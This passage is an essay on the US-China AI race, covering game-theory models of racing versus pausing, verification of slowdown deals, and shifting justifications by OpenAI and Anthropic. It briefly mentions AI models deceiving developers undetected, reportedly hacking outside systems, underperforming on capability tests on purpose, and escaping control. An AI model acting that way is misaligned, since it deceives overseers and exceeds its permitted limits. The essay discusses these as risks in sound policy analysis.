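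This is a strong reply to people like Aschenbrenner, who expect superintelligence to bring military dominance. It is weaker against Anthropic, which expects a long contest without a finish line. A modest lead would give China less reason to attack and engineers more time to work on control. But it would also give America less reason to take large risks to be first.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a state concerned only with its own survival might still race. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider both outcomes equally bad, they will build it. But the 20% is a guess about what China would do if America held back. If an offer of mutual restraint could cut that chance to 5%, they should make it.

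During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't require states to put humanity ahead of their own interests, because they think the dangers give each state a selfish reason to prefer mutual restraint.

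### Attacking before it is too late

A preventive attack is an attack by a state that expects to be weaker later. The leading state might sincerely promise not to abuse its future power, but once it had that power, nobody could hold it to the promise.

An example with invented figures illustrates why a growing lead is dangerous. Suppose Chinese leaders value their present independence at 1, American domination at 0.2 and nuclear war at 0. They think an attack on American data centres would end the threat but carry a 30% risk of nuclear war, so attacking is worth 0.7. If they see a 20% chance that America's lead will end in domination, waiting is worth 0.84, so they wait. If that chance rises to 50%, waiting is worth 0.6, so attacking looks better. The long lead that would give American companies time for safety work could therefore also provoke an attack.

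There is little direct evidence about how likely this is. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which lagging states regularly started military conflicts, but the players didn't face the risks of a real war.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Matthew Rendall, examines the risks of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. It gives several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The temptation to attack would be greatest if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share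 of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

They also describe how a race could lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing it would win. Faster automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a state that feared losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack might let a machine decide whether to launch them.

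The early nuclear age suggests that a rival is more likely to speed up its own programme than to attack. Only America had the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build one within weeks of Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union did not start a war to end the American monopoly.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states prevent a race by deterring each other from seeking dominance, with each ready to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deserves study because it could buy time, but they see serious problems. AI may become so good at defending data centres that only missiles could stop a project, and a government might fire them because of a mistaken report. Better algorithms may also eventually make large data centres unnecessary, which would leave no obvious target.

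### How competition erodes safety

The idea that racing leads developers to take less care goes back to a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. Care slows a team down, but if a careless team wins, the result may be a disaster for everyone. Teams therefore take fewer precautions than they would without competitors.

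In their model, the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, because a team that fears a rival's victory will take more risks to prevent it. The danger can also grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Two teams that learn they are evenly matched are each strongly tempted to skimp on safety, since a little extra speed could decide the race.

Roussel and colleagues similarly find, in their 2026 model of two states, that restraint becomes easier when the loser has less to fear. They say this agrees with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's work and with a 2024 model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager. They also find that certainty about the technology encourages racing.

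The result about knowledge complicates arms control, which depends on inspections. Confirming that a rival has stopped may calm everyone down, but revealing that it is only a month behind may alarm them. Katzke and Futerman also discuss the risk that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may expose military secrets. They expect this to be manageable because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI. That seems optimistic, because the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell ordinary AI products and use similar chips for both.

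### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel and colleagues work out when two selfish states would stop racing. Each state either races or pauses. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. In their main case, racing against an equally capable rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

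Their formulas can be restated using *V*, which here means how good each state thinks life under its rival would be, on the earlier scale where its own safe victory is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0. For two evenly matched states, the results are:

| | Speed usually wins | Outcome less predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *V* below 0.61 | *V* below 0.43 |
| Trust dilemma | *V* from 0.61 to 0.90 | *V* from 0.43 to 0.68 |
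| Both pause | *V* above 0.90 | *V* above 0.68 |

In the middle row, each state would pause if it expected the other to pause, and in the bottom row, each would pause even if the other raced. Each government has its own *V*, and China's depends on how it expects a dominant America to behave. Anything that makes defeat less frightening, such as a believable commitment about how the winner would treat the loser, makes it easier to pause.

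The results change if one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. In the case where speed usually wins, the leader pauses whenever *V* is above about 0.57, but the follower keeps racing until *V* passes about 0.78. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. American supporters of racing fear exactly this from China, and in this case American racing isn't what makes China race.

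The model generously assumes that a state that pauses can still win, and that its AI is then perfectly safe. It also assumes that each state chooses only once and that the contest ends when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would push states towards a pause, but most of their evidence is American or British, such as opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. It offers little insight into how Chinese leaders see the danger. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Dung is also one of the seven, so this model, the prisoner's dilemma analysis and the paper on the triple risk aren't independent of one another.

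### Catching a cheat

An agreement would need some way to catch cheating. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* accepts that the two governments should discuss AI, but says China has little willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments.

Gan has modelled an agreement to pause between two countries that would both like to cheat. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, but a country that secretly continues and gets away with it gets 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, the rival resumes work and both end up in an ordinary race, where each gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

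So imperfect monitoring can deter a rational country from cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which won't reassure a government that thinks its rival is reckless.

Monitoring also has to improve over time. Countries keep adding compute during a pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years it would need fewer than six. The leader must therefore detect cheating sooner, which costs more. The agreement in Gan's example stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the period to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

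Gan chose the payoffs and costs to illustrate the method, so the dates aren't forecasts. Even with good monitoring, a race remains a stable outcome in the model, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

### Changing the rival's payoffs

Goldstein and Salib propose threatening China with trade restrictions to change the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. In the original game, China gets 4 by racing while America holds back and 3 if both hold back. If the restrictions lowered China's payoff from racing by more than 1, it would do better to hold back when America does. America would also need a reason to hold back, since under the same payoffs it does better by racing once China has stopped.

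A threat of this kind works only if China can avoid the penalty by agreeing. If America plans to keep its chip controls whatever China does, to stay permanently ahead, the controls give China no reason to slow down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites analysts who argue that the controls have pushed Chinese companies to design around them, and may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. If so, China is learning to manage without American chips, and the threat will become less effective the longer America waits to use it in a negotiation.

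### Companies with their own reasons to hurry

These models mostly treat each country as a single player, but private companies do most of the building. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow only itself, so one that stops alone may fall behind without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to an estimated $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years.

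A government can remove much of the commercial pressure on AI companies to hurry by setting the same limits for all of them. Without such limits, American companies may keep hurrying even if no official in Washington wants a race. Chinese leaders would find it hard to tell from outside whether the American government had chosen to race, and might start racing in response.

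## When a justification for racing expires

In 1976 several prisoners escaped from the jail in Washington, DC. At their trial they said that guards had beaten and threatened them. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that this wasn't enough, because they had stayed at large for a month or more. An escaped prisoner who pleads duress or necessity has to show that he tried to give himself up once the danger had passed.

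A lesser-evil argument justifies the danger a democracy creates by racing only while the rival's victory is a real threat and racing still helps to prevent it. A country that keeps racing once either condition fails needs another justification.

### Five facts that would end the argument

An expiry condition is a fact which, once it holds, removes the justification for continuing. Five of them follow from the premises of the racing argument and from the requirement that racing be necessary:

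1. The rival isn't trying to build advanced AI, or can't succeed.
2. The democracy's lead is long enough for it to slow down and still be first.
3. Nobody can control the system, so it matters little who builds it.
4. The democracy's control would no longer be better than the rival's.
5. The two sides could agree to slow down, and each could check that the other was doing so.

Any one of these would be enough to end the argument. It would also end if the rival developed advanced AI first, since racing could no longer prevent that. But someone who expects the race to have no definite end might never admit that this had happened.

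### Doubt about the rival

Rotblat stayed at Los Alamos for most of 1944 because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut to the bomb. People who reason like this may never stop racing, because nobody can prove that a hostile country has no secret project.

How much doubt justifies continuing depends on how dangerous the work is. Rotblat thought of the bomb as a deterrent that nobody would use, so even a small chance of a German bomb seemed a good enough reason to carry on. Racing to build AI adds a danger of its own. Suppose that racing would certainly keep the rival from winning, but adds *r* to the chance of catastrophe. If *p* is the chance that the rival would win otherwise, and *V* is again the value of life under the rival, then racing is worth 1 − *r* and holding back is worth 1 − *p*(1 − *V*). Racing is better only if

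*p* > *r* / (1 − *V*)

If racing adds five percentage points of risk and life under the rival would be half as good, *p* has to be above 10%. Someone who thinks the harm averted must be at least twice the harm done would need *p* to be at least 20%.

A good search can push *p* below these thresholds without proving that the rival has no secret project. Suppose officials start with a 50% estimate that the rival has a serious one, and their spies would find such a project four times out of five. If the spies find nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. If a second, independent search also finds nothing, it falls to about 4%, and the chance that the rival would actually win is lower still. Officials still wouldn't be certain, but the case for racing would no longer hold. To avoid moving the threshold later, they should decide before the search what result would change their minds.

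This condition doesn't hold today, as anyone can confirm by testing Chinese models. It is much harder to tell whether Chinese companies would keep their pace if American companies slowed down. Asking the Chinese government to agree to a mutual slowdown would take little effort and provide some evidence about that.

### Spending a lead

The justification for haste weakens as a lead grows. If America leads by four to eight months, its companies could probably spend two or three months on safety and still be ahead, even at the low end of that range.

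Companies know how good their own unreleased models are, and governments may know something about the rival's, but neither tells the public much. Doubt about the size of the lead is a reason to use the low estimate and plan a shorter slowdown, rather than none. It is also a reason to improve security, because a thief who copied the best model could erase most of the lead in a day.

American officials talk as though the US lead over China were long. Trump said on 26 September that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Asked about working with China, he said he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot". In November Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent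 says* (2026).

Trump treats America's lead as a reason to press on, but a long lead would also allow America to slow down. He could reply that America is ahead because it hurried, and would lose its lead if it stopped. That is partly true, but much of the lead comes from chips, and Chinese companies would still be short of those if American companies took more time over safety.

### Losing control, or losing democracy

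If nobody can control advanced AI, a dictator can't use it to build an obedient army. His project would still endanger everyone, so other countries would have a strong reason to stop it but no reason to build the same thing first.

The evidence for this would probably be a series of failures. For example, developers might train a model to stop deceiving people, then find that the next, more capable model had learned to deceive them without getting caught. Employees would see such failures first, but their managers might not want to hear about them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outsiders with access to a company's internal records would be harder to ignore, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun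 working with such evaluators.

Doubt about whether a system can be controlled should count against building it. A company that stops for a month over a false alarm loses a month, but one that dismisses a real alarm may never be able to correct the mistake. Defenders of racing can answer that defeat by an authoritarian rival might be just as permanent. That is a serious objection to a long pause when the lead is short, but a much weaker one to a pause of a few weeks. Still, nobody can prove that a system will never escape, so demanding certainty would be as unreasonable here as it was about the German bomb. It would make more sense to set a maximum acceptable risk in advance and require the company to show that its system is below it.

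Public evidence can partly show whether a democracy would still be the better winner. Voters and judges would know if a president ignored a court order or refused to leave office. They might not know if the army's AI systems were secretly loyal to him, which perhaps only a few engineers could discover. The people with the most power to stop the race would also have the least reason to admit that the democracy was no longer the better winner.

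Democracies usually weaken gradually, so nobody should wait for proof that one has failed. As the chance of a takeover rises, winning the race becomes less valuable, and the amount of risk a country can justify taking to win falls.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

An agreement ends the justification for racing only if it slows both sides and lets each check on the other. The two governments discussed AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, so their announcements can be compared with that standard.

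*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue before Xi's visit to Washington in late September. At the time, Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After the three-day summit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

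Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it, or what each side would tell the other. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the working-level contacts were valuable.

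Trump made his remark about not integrating with China the day after the White House published its account of the summit. Three days later, on 29 September, he signed an accord on AI safety with six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal obligations (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start" (Basu). The accord does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI, and China is not a party to it.

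Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue in a speech in New York in the second week of November. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), he said the two countries would share their methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he expected them to warn each other of serious incidents. He didn't commit to slowing down. Trump had recently told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails but feared regulation would leave America far behind China. He wrongly claimed that China, which has its own AI rules, had no such restrictions.

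On 16 November the US government announced tighter chip controls, and three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed to have at least some basic safeguards but hadn't discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day he said they would "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs). The account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua doesn't mention guardrails, but says Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control (reproduced in Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

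The most specific result was an agreement between the two presidents, reported by Bessent, that a human must be involved before any major military operation. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even if the agreement works perfectly, it limits only how armies use AI, and companies can still build it as fast as they like. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead (AsiaOne).

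By early December neither government had agreed to limit the capability of its models, the computing power used to train them, or the pace of development, so the fifth expiry condition hasn't been met. This doesn't prove that an agreement can't be reached, because neither government has publicly proposed a mutual slowdown. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea in September, and Trump has said he won't slow development. A government that has never offered a slowdown can't justify racing by saying the other side would refuse. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

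The incident channel could still be useful. If a Chinese company lost control of its agents and Beijing told Washington within hours, American officials would learn something about the danger and about whether Chinese officials could be trusted to report it. The same goes for an American warning to Beijing. A year of silence would be harder to interpret, since it could mean there had been no serious incidents or that both sides were hiding them.

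### Checking that the other side has slowed down

In his September exchange with Anton Leicht for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer called the science of verification "nascent" and said it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. He mentioned a statement in which nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development. Nothing the two governments have announced since September includes a method of verification.

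Before inspectors can check a limit, somebody has to define it. Leicht listed several possibilities, including limits on what models can do, on how companies allocate their computing power, and on the balance between running existing models and developing new ones. Inspectors would have different problems with each:

- **Capabilities.** Testers can measure what a model can do if a company gives it to them. They can't test one that the company has hidden, and a model might do badly on purpose.
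- **Computing power.** Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder.
- **AI research by AI.** From outside, a company whose AI is designing its successor may look like any other busy software company. Inspectors would probably need to see its internal records.

The most obvious way to get access to those records is to have evaluators work inside the companies. Under Amodei's proposal, they would see internal models, logs and communications, and could investigate incidents. This could work fairly well among American companies, but Chinese officials wouldn't necessarily believe evaluators invited by Anthropic. They would want their own people there, which American officials would see as an opportunity for spying. Chinese companies would have the same worry about American inspectors.

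Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a chance of about one in three of catching it in time was enough. But nobody can estimate that chance for a real agreement until the two sides decide what would count as cheating.

The research organisation RAND has recommended that the United States start building technology now to verify possible agreements. The wider strategy, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), is meant to keep the country's options open and also includes learning more about the computing power behind AI systems at home and abroad. Supporters of racing should like this recommendation, since it doesn't require anyone to slow down or trust China. A government that says it must race because it couldn't verify an agreement, but declines to fund research that might make verification possible, is helping to preserve its own excuse for racing.

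### When the builders say they would stop

Rotblat had an unusually clear condition for leaving the Manhattan Project, which was that Germany wasn't building a bomb. AI companies have also said when they would stop or hold back, but their conditions are harder to test.

In his November essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it was possible to build AI safely. The promise is important because he didn't add an exception for China. But it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have staked a great deal of money and many years of work on safe AI being possible.

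It is also very hard to show that something is impossible. If every current method of controlling AI failed, Anthropic could still believe that a better one would turn up. Amodei argues in the same essay that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, so he could blame a disaster at another company on that company's bad choices. Evidence of serious danger apparently isn't enough to trigger the condition. In a leaked share prospectus that Basu describes, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while it carried on building AI.

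Anthropic could make the promise much easier to test by naming a result that would change its mind. For example, it could ask one team to train a harmful hidden goal into a model and another to find and remove it. It could then commit to stop training stronger models if the second team kept failing as models became more capable. Some of Amodei's legislative proposals come closer to this. He wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company was obeying such a limit if the law defined it in numbers.

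Altman and Brockman's proposal to require adequate safeguards at each new level of capability is easier to test in principle. Outsiders could measure a model's abilities and check whether the company had published its evidence. But the result depends on who judges the safeguards. If the company does, the requirement may only delay it until it writes a persuasive report. The requirement would be a real stopping condition if an independent body had the power to refuse approval.

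Their statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control is much harder to apply. People might give up control gradually, letting AI make one more kind of decision each month, with no single day on which anyone could say they had surrendered it.

OpenAI's pause in September is better evidence than either statement because it shows that a leading company can stop, at least briefly, without waiting for China. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

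These conditions all concern safety. Neither company has promised to slow down if China falls far behind, though anyone racing only because of China should be willing to. Trump and Bessent didn't name such a condition in their statements that autumn either. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, as some AI companies already have.

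## How the stated reasons for racing have changed

Some American AI developers worried about Google before they worried about China. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In the same email, which is among the court documents in The Tech Emails Files, he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". People now make the same argument about China. Since the conclusion has stayed the same while the rival has changed, the rival may never have been the real reason for racing.

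### OpenAI's changing rival

A month later Altman proposed that the new laboratory should create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He thought the safest future was one in which many people shared the technology. In November 2015, in an email that OpenAI later published, he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. By 2017 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had told Musk that he shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". He added that Musk's plans for OpenAI could make Musk a dictator.

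In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, but it named no rival. It also feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

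In 2023 Altman gave a reason for speed that did not depend on a rival. A forum copy of his post, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, says that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If AGI came later, the world would have more chips, and a developer could put them all to work on the new system at once. Progress might then be too sudden for anyone to manage. One objection is that extra years of preparation could be worth more than a gentler transition.

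OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also cited the charter's promise and predicted that developers would need to slow down together at critical moments. It warned that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead could do grievous harm, though it didn't name any regime. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the post to an oil company's promise to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

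The argument about chips soon became harder to defend. In early 2024 the press reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chipmaking. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argued that this worked against OpenAI's own safety reasoning, and its author later noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. OpenAI could reply that chips already in use can't cause a sudden jump, but a company that feared a surplus of chips would have had little reason to help create one.

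By July 2024, OpenAI was talking about China. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in The Washington Post that either democracies or authoritarian states would shape AI. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with its R1 model, OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was narrowing. It also asked to be allowed to train on copyrighted material and for relief from state AI laws.

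A year later, the stated danger was in America again. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way. He didn't mention China. He promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles changed, but he didn't mention the charter's promise to stop and help a safer project. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, although the charter was still on its website in June.

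On a charitable reading, the stated reasons all reflect a worry that someone will control AI alone, whether Google, Hassabis, an autocracy or a few companies. But OpenAI is now one of those few companies. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman's remedy is to give everyone access to AI rather than to have many competing providers, so OpenAI can stay at the centre.

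### Anthropic's case for the frontier

Anthropic's first rival was arguably OpenAI. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). They wanted to build powerful AI carefully and get other companies to copy them. For example, Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

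This reason for staying at the frontier would apply even if China had no AI companies. China became more prominent in Anthropic's later statements, first in Amodei's 2024 essay about a coalition of democracies and then in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic predicted that people would probably look back on 2026 as "the breakaway opportunity for American AI".

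Three months before that paper, Anthropic had dropped its main promise to slow or halt development if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy's third version, from February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to do this alone. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

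When Amodei called for pacing in September, his reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and AI's faster progress. The attack was new, but Anthropic had already forecast the acceleration in a May paper and used it to argue that America urgently needed to secure its lead. The same acceleration was therefore a reason first to build a lead and then to slow down. These positions are compatible if the lead is meant to be used for safety, but Anthropic wrote much more in May about getting the lead than about using it.

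### Washington's changing prize

The US government has seen China as its rival throughout, but its goal in the race has changed. In November 2024, a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan-style programme for the United States to acquire AGI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused more on building data centres, cutting regulation and exporting American AI. A government can race to sell the most AI without believing in superintelligence, so a lesser-evil argument was less necessary to justify the plan.

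The commission made its proposal two months before DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's success, which people often give as the reason for America's urgency, therefore can't explain the proposal, but it probably explains some of the alarm that followed.

### New facts or new excuses

The innocent explanation is that the reasons changed because the world did, as one would expect of a company's reasons over a decade in which AI changed so much. In 2015 Google had the strongest AI researchers and no Chinese company was close, so it made sense to fear Google more than China, but fearing China makes more sense now. The case for caution has changed too. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a revised share prospectus in which Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

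The other explanation is that people had already decided to build AI and found reasons afterwards. They needn't be lying, because someone whose salary, shares and friendships depend on continuing will tend to find the arguments for it persuasive. The sums involved are now enormous. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Large projects also tend to continue when their original purpose changes, as the atomic bomb project did when its target moved from Germany to Japan.

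*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a forum essay that describes itself as one-sided, argues for this second explanation. It says that OpenAI's researchers scaled up the company's models "under a safety guise", and that some of these researchers then founded a supposedly safety-first company that competed on capabilities. It argues that each step brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing else these people did could make up for it.

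Changes in a company's stated reasons don't prove that it is rationalising. It may have several good reasons and give each audience the one that audience cares about, so it will talk to senators about China. The evidence is also lopsided. Outsiders can read OpenAI's early emails because Musk sued the company, but Anthropic's founders haven't had to hand over theirs.

### Four tests

Four questions help to distinguish the two explanations. Did the speaker admit that the old reason no longer applied? Did the speaker's behaviour change along with the reason? Did the speaker write down a stopping condition beforehand and keep to it? Does the new reason serve the speaker's interests?

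| | Old reason openly retired? | Conduct changed to match? | Earlier stopping condition? | Favours the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI turns from Google to China | No | Little | Yes, missing from its 2026 principles | Yes |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitments | Partly | It kept building | Yes, withdrawn | Yes |
| Anthropic calls for pacing | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly |
| US government turns from AGI to exports | No | Inconsistently | No | Yes |

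The stopping conditions are the best evidence, because nobody can tailor a condition to fit events that haven't happened yet. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote one when it required little sacrifice, and each moved away from it as it came closer to requiring a large one. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic, a company founded for safety reasons, was at or near the front and expected transformative AI by 2028. That looks close to the situation described in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI could have argued that Anthropic wasn't careful enough to deserve its help, or that Anthropic's chances of success were below even, but Altman made neither argument in his principles.

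By 2026, Anthropic stood to lose more by keeping the promise than it did when it made it in 2023. Anthropic could argue that it has since learned that stopping alone only gives the lead to someone less careful. This is a respectable argument, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it already had competitors, so it doesn't explain what changed.

Companies rarely announce that an old reason no longer applies. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. Amodei did much better in September, when he explained his earlier view on slowing down, why he had held it, and what had changed.

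Anthropic's fear of China looks more sincere than OpenAI's, judging by what each company has done. Anthropic supports export controls and refuses to sell to companies based in China, while Mowshowitz says that OpenAI has stopped supporting the controls. The US government has been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chip in return for a quarter of the revenue, but eleven months later his administration tightened the rules on China's use of American chips abroad.

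Military work is harder to interpret. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. They could have done so because they feared Chinese military power or because they wanted defence contracts.

Calls to slow down deserve the same suspicion. Amodei published his call three days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. The announcement drew wide attention, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amodei also said that coordinated pacing wouldn't sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which would like the government to require others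 to do the testing it already does. Karpf compares evaluators with desks at Anthropic to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale.

This doesn't make pacing a bad idea. True reasons often benefit the people who give them, so the fourth test mostly shows whose claims need outside checking. A company acting against its interest, as OpenAI did when it paused in September, is also evidence of sincerity.

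### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement accusing the company of this kind of rationalisation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control, "yet races to build it first". It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and condemns its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Jeff McMahan, the philosopher whose work on lesser-evil justifications is cited above, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

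*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) announced the statement, and *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened its safety policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The first charge is serious, given Amodei's own warnings about such work. The second is accurate, although the statement's word "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic published the new policy and Amodei has defended it in public. The third is disputed. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's AI safety law, than the one that passed. Mowshowitz replies that a draft federal bill Anthropic gave to Congress would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill. Amodei concedes that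 Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

The fourth test applies to the accusers too. A few signatories run other AI companies and might gain if investors trusted Anthropic less, but most of the philosophers and mathematicians on the list have no obvious stake.

Ten days after the statement, Nolan quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who said the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Amodei explains the company's position more fully in his essay of 30 November. He argues that because the danger depends on how people build AI, a careful company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company. He admits to many mistakes, but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. He had listed examples in October, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, the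 delayed release of Claude Mythos Preview and the clash with the Pentagon.

These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic is sincere about safety, but much weaker evidence that it makes the world safer, because its presence gave the other companies one more competitor to keep up with. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. They could be right even if Anthropic is the most careful company, because the leading company is usually the first to build whatever turns out to be dangerous.
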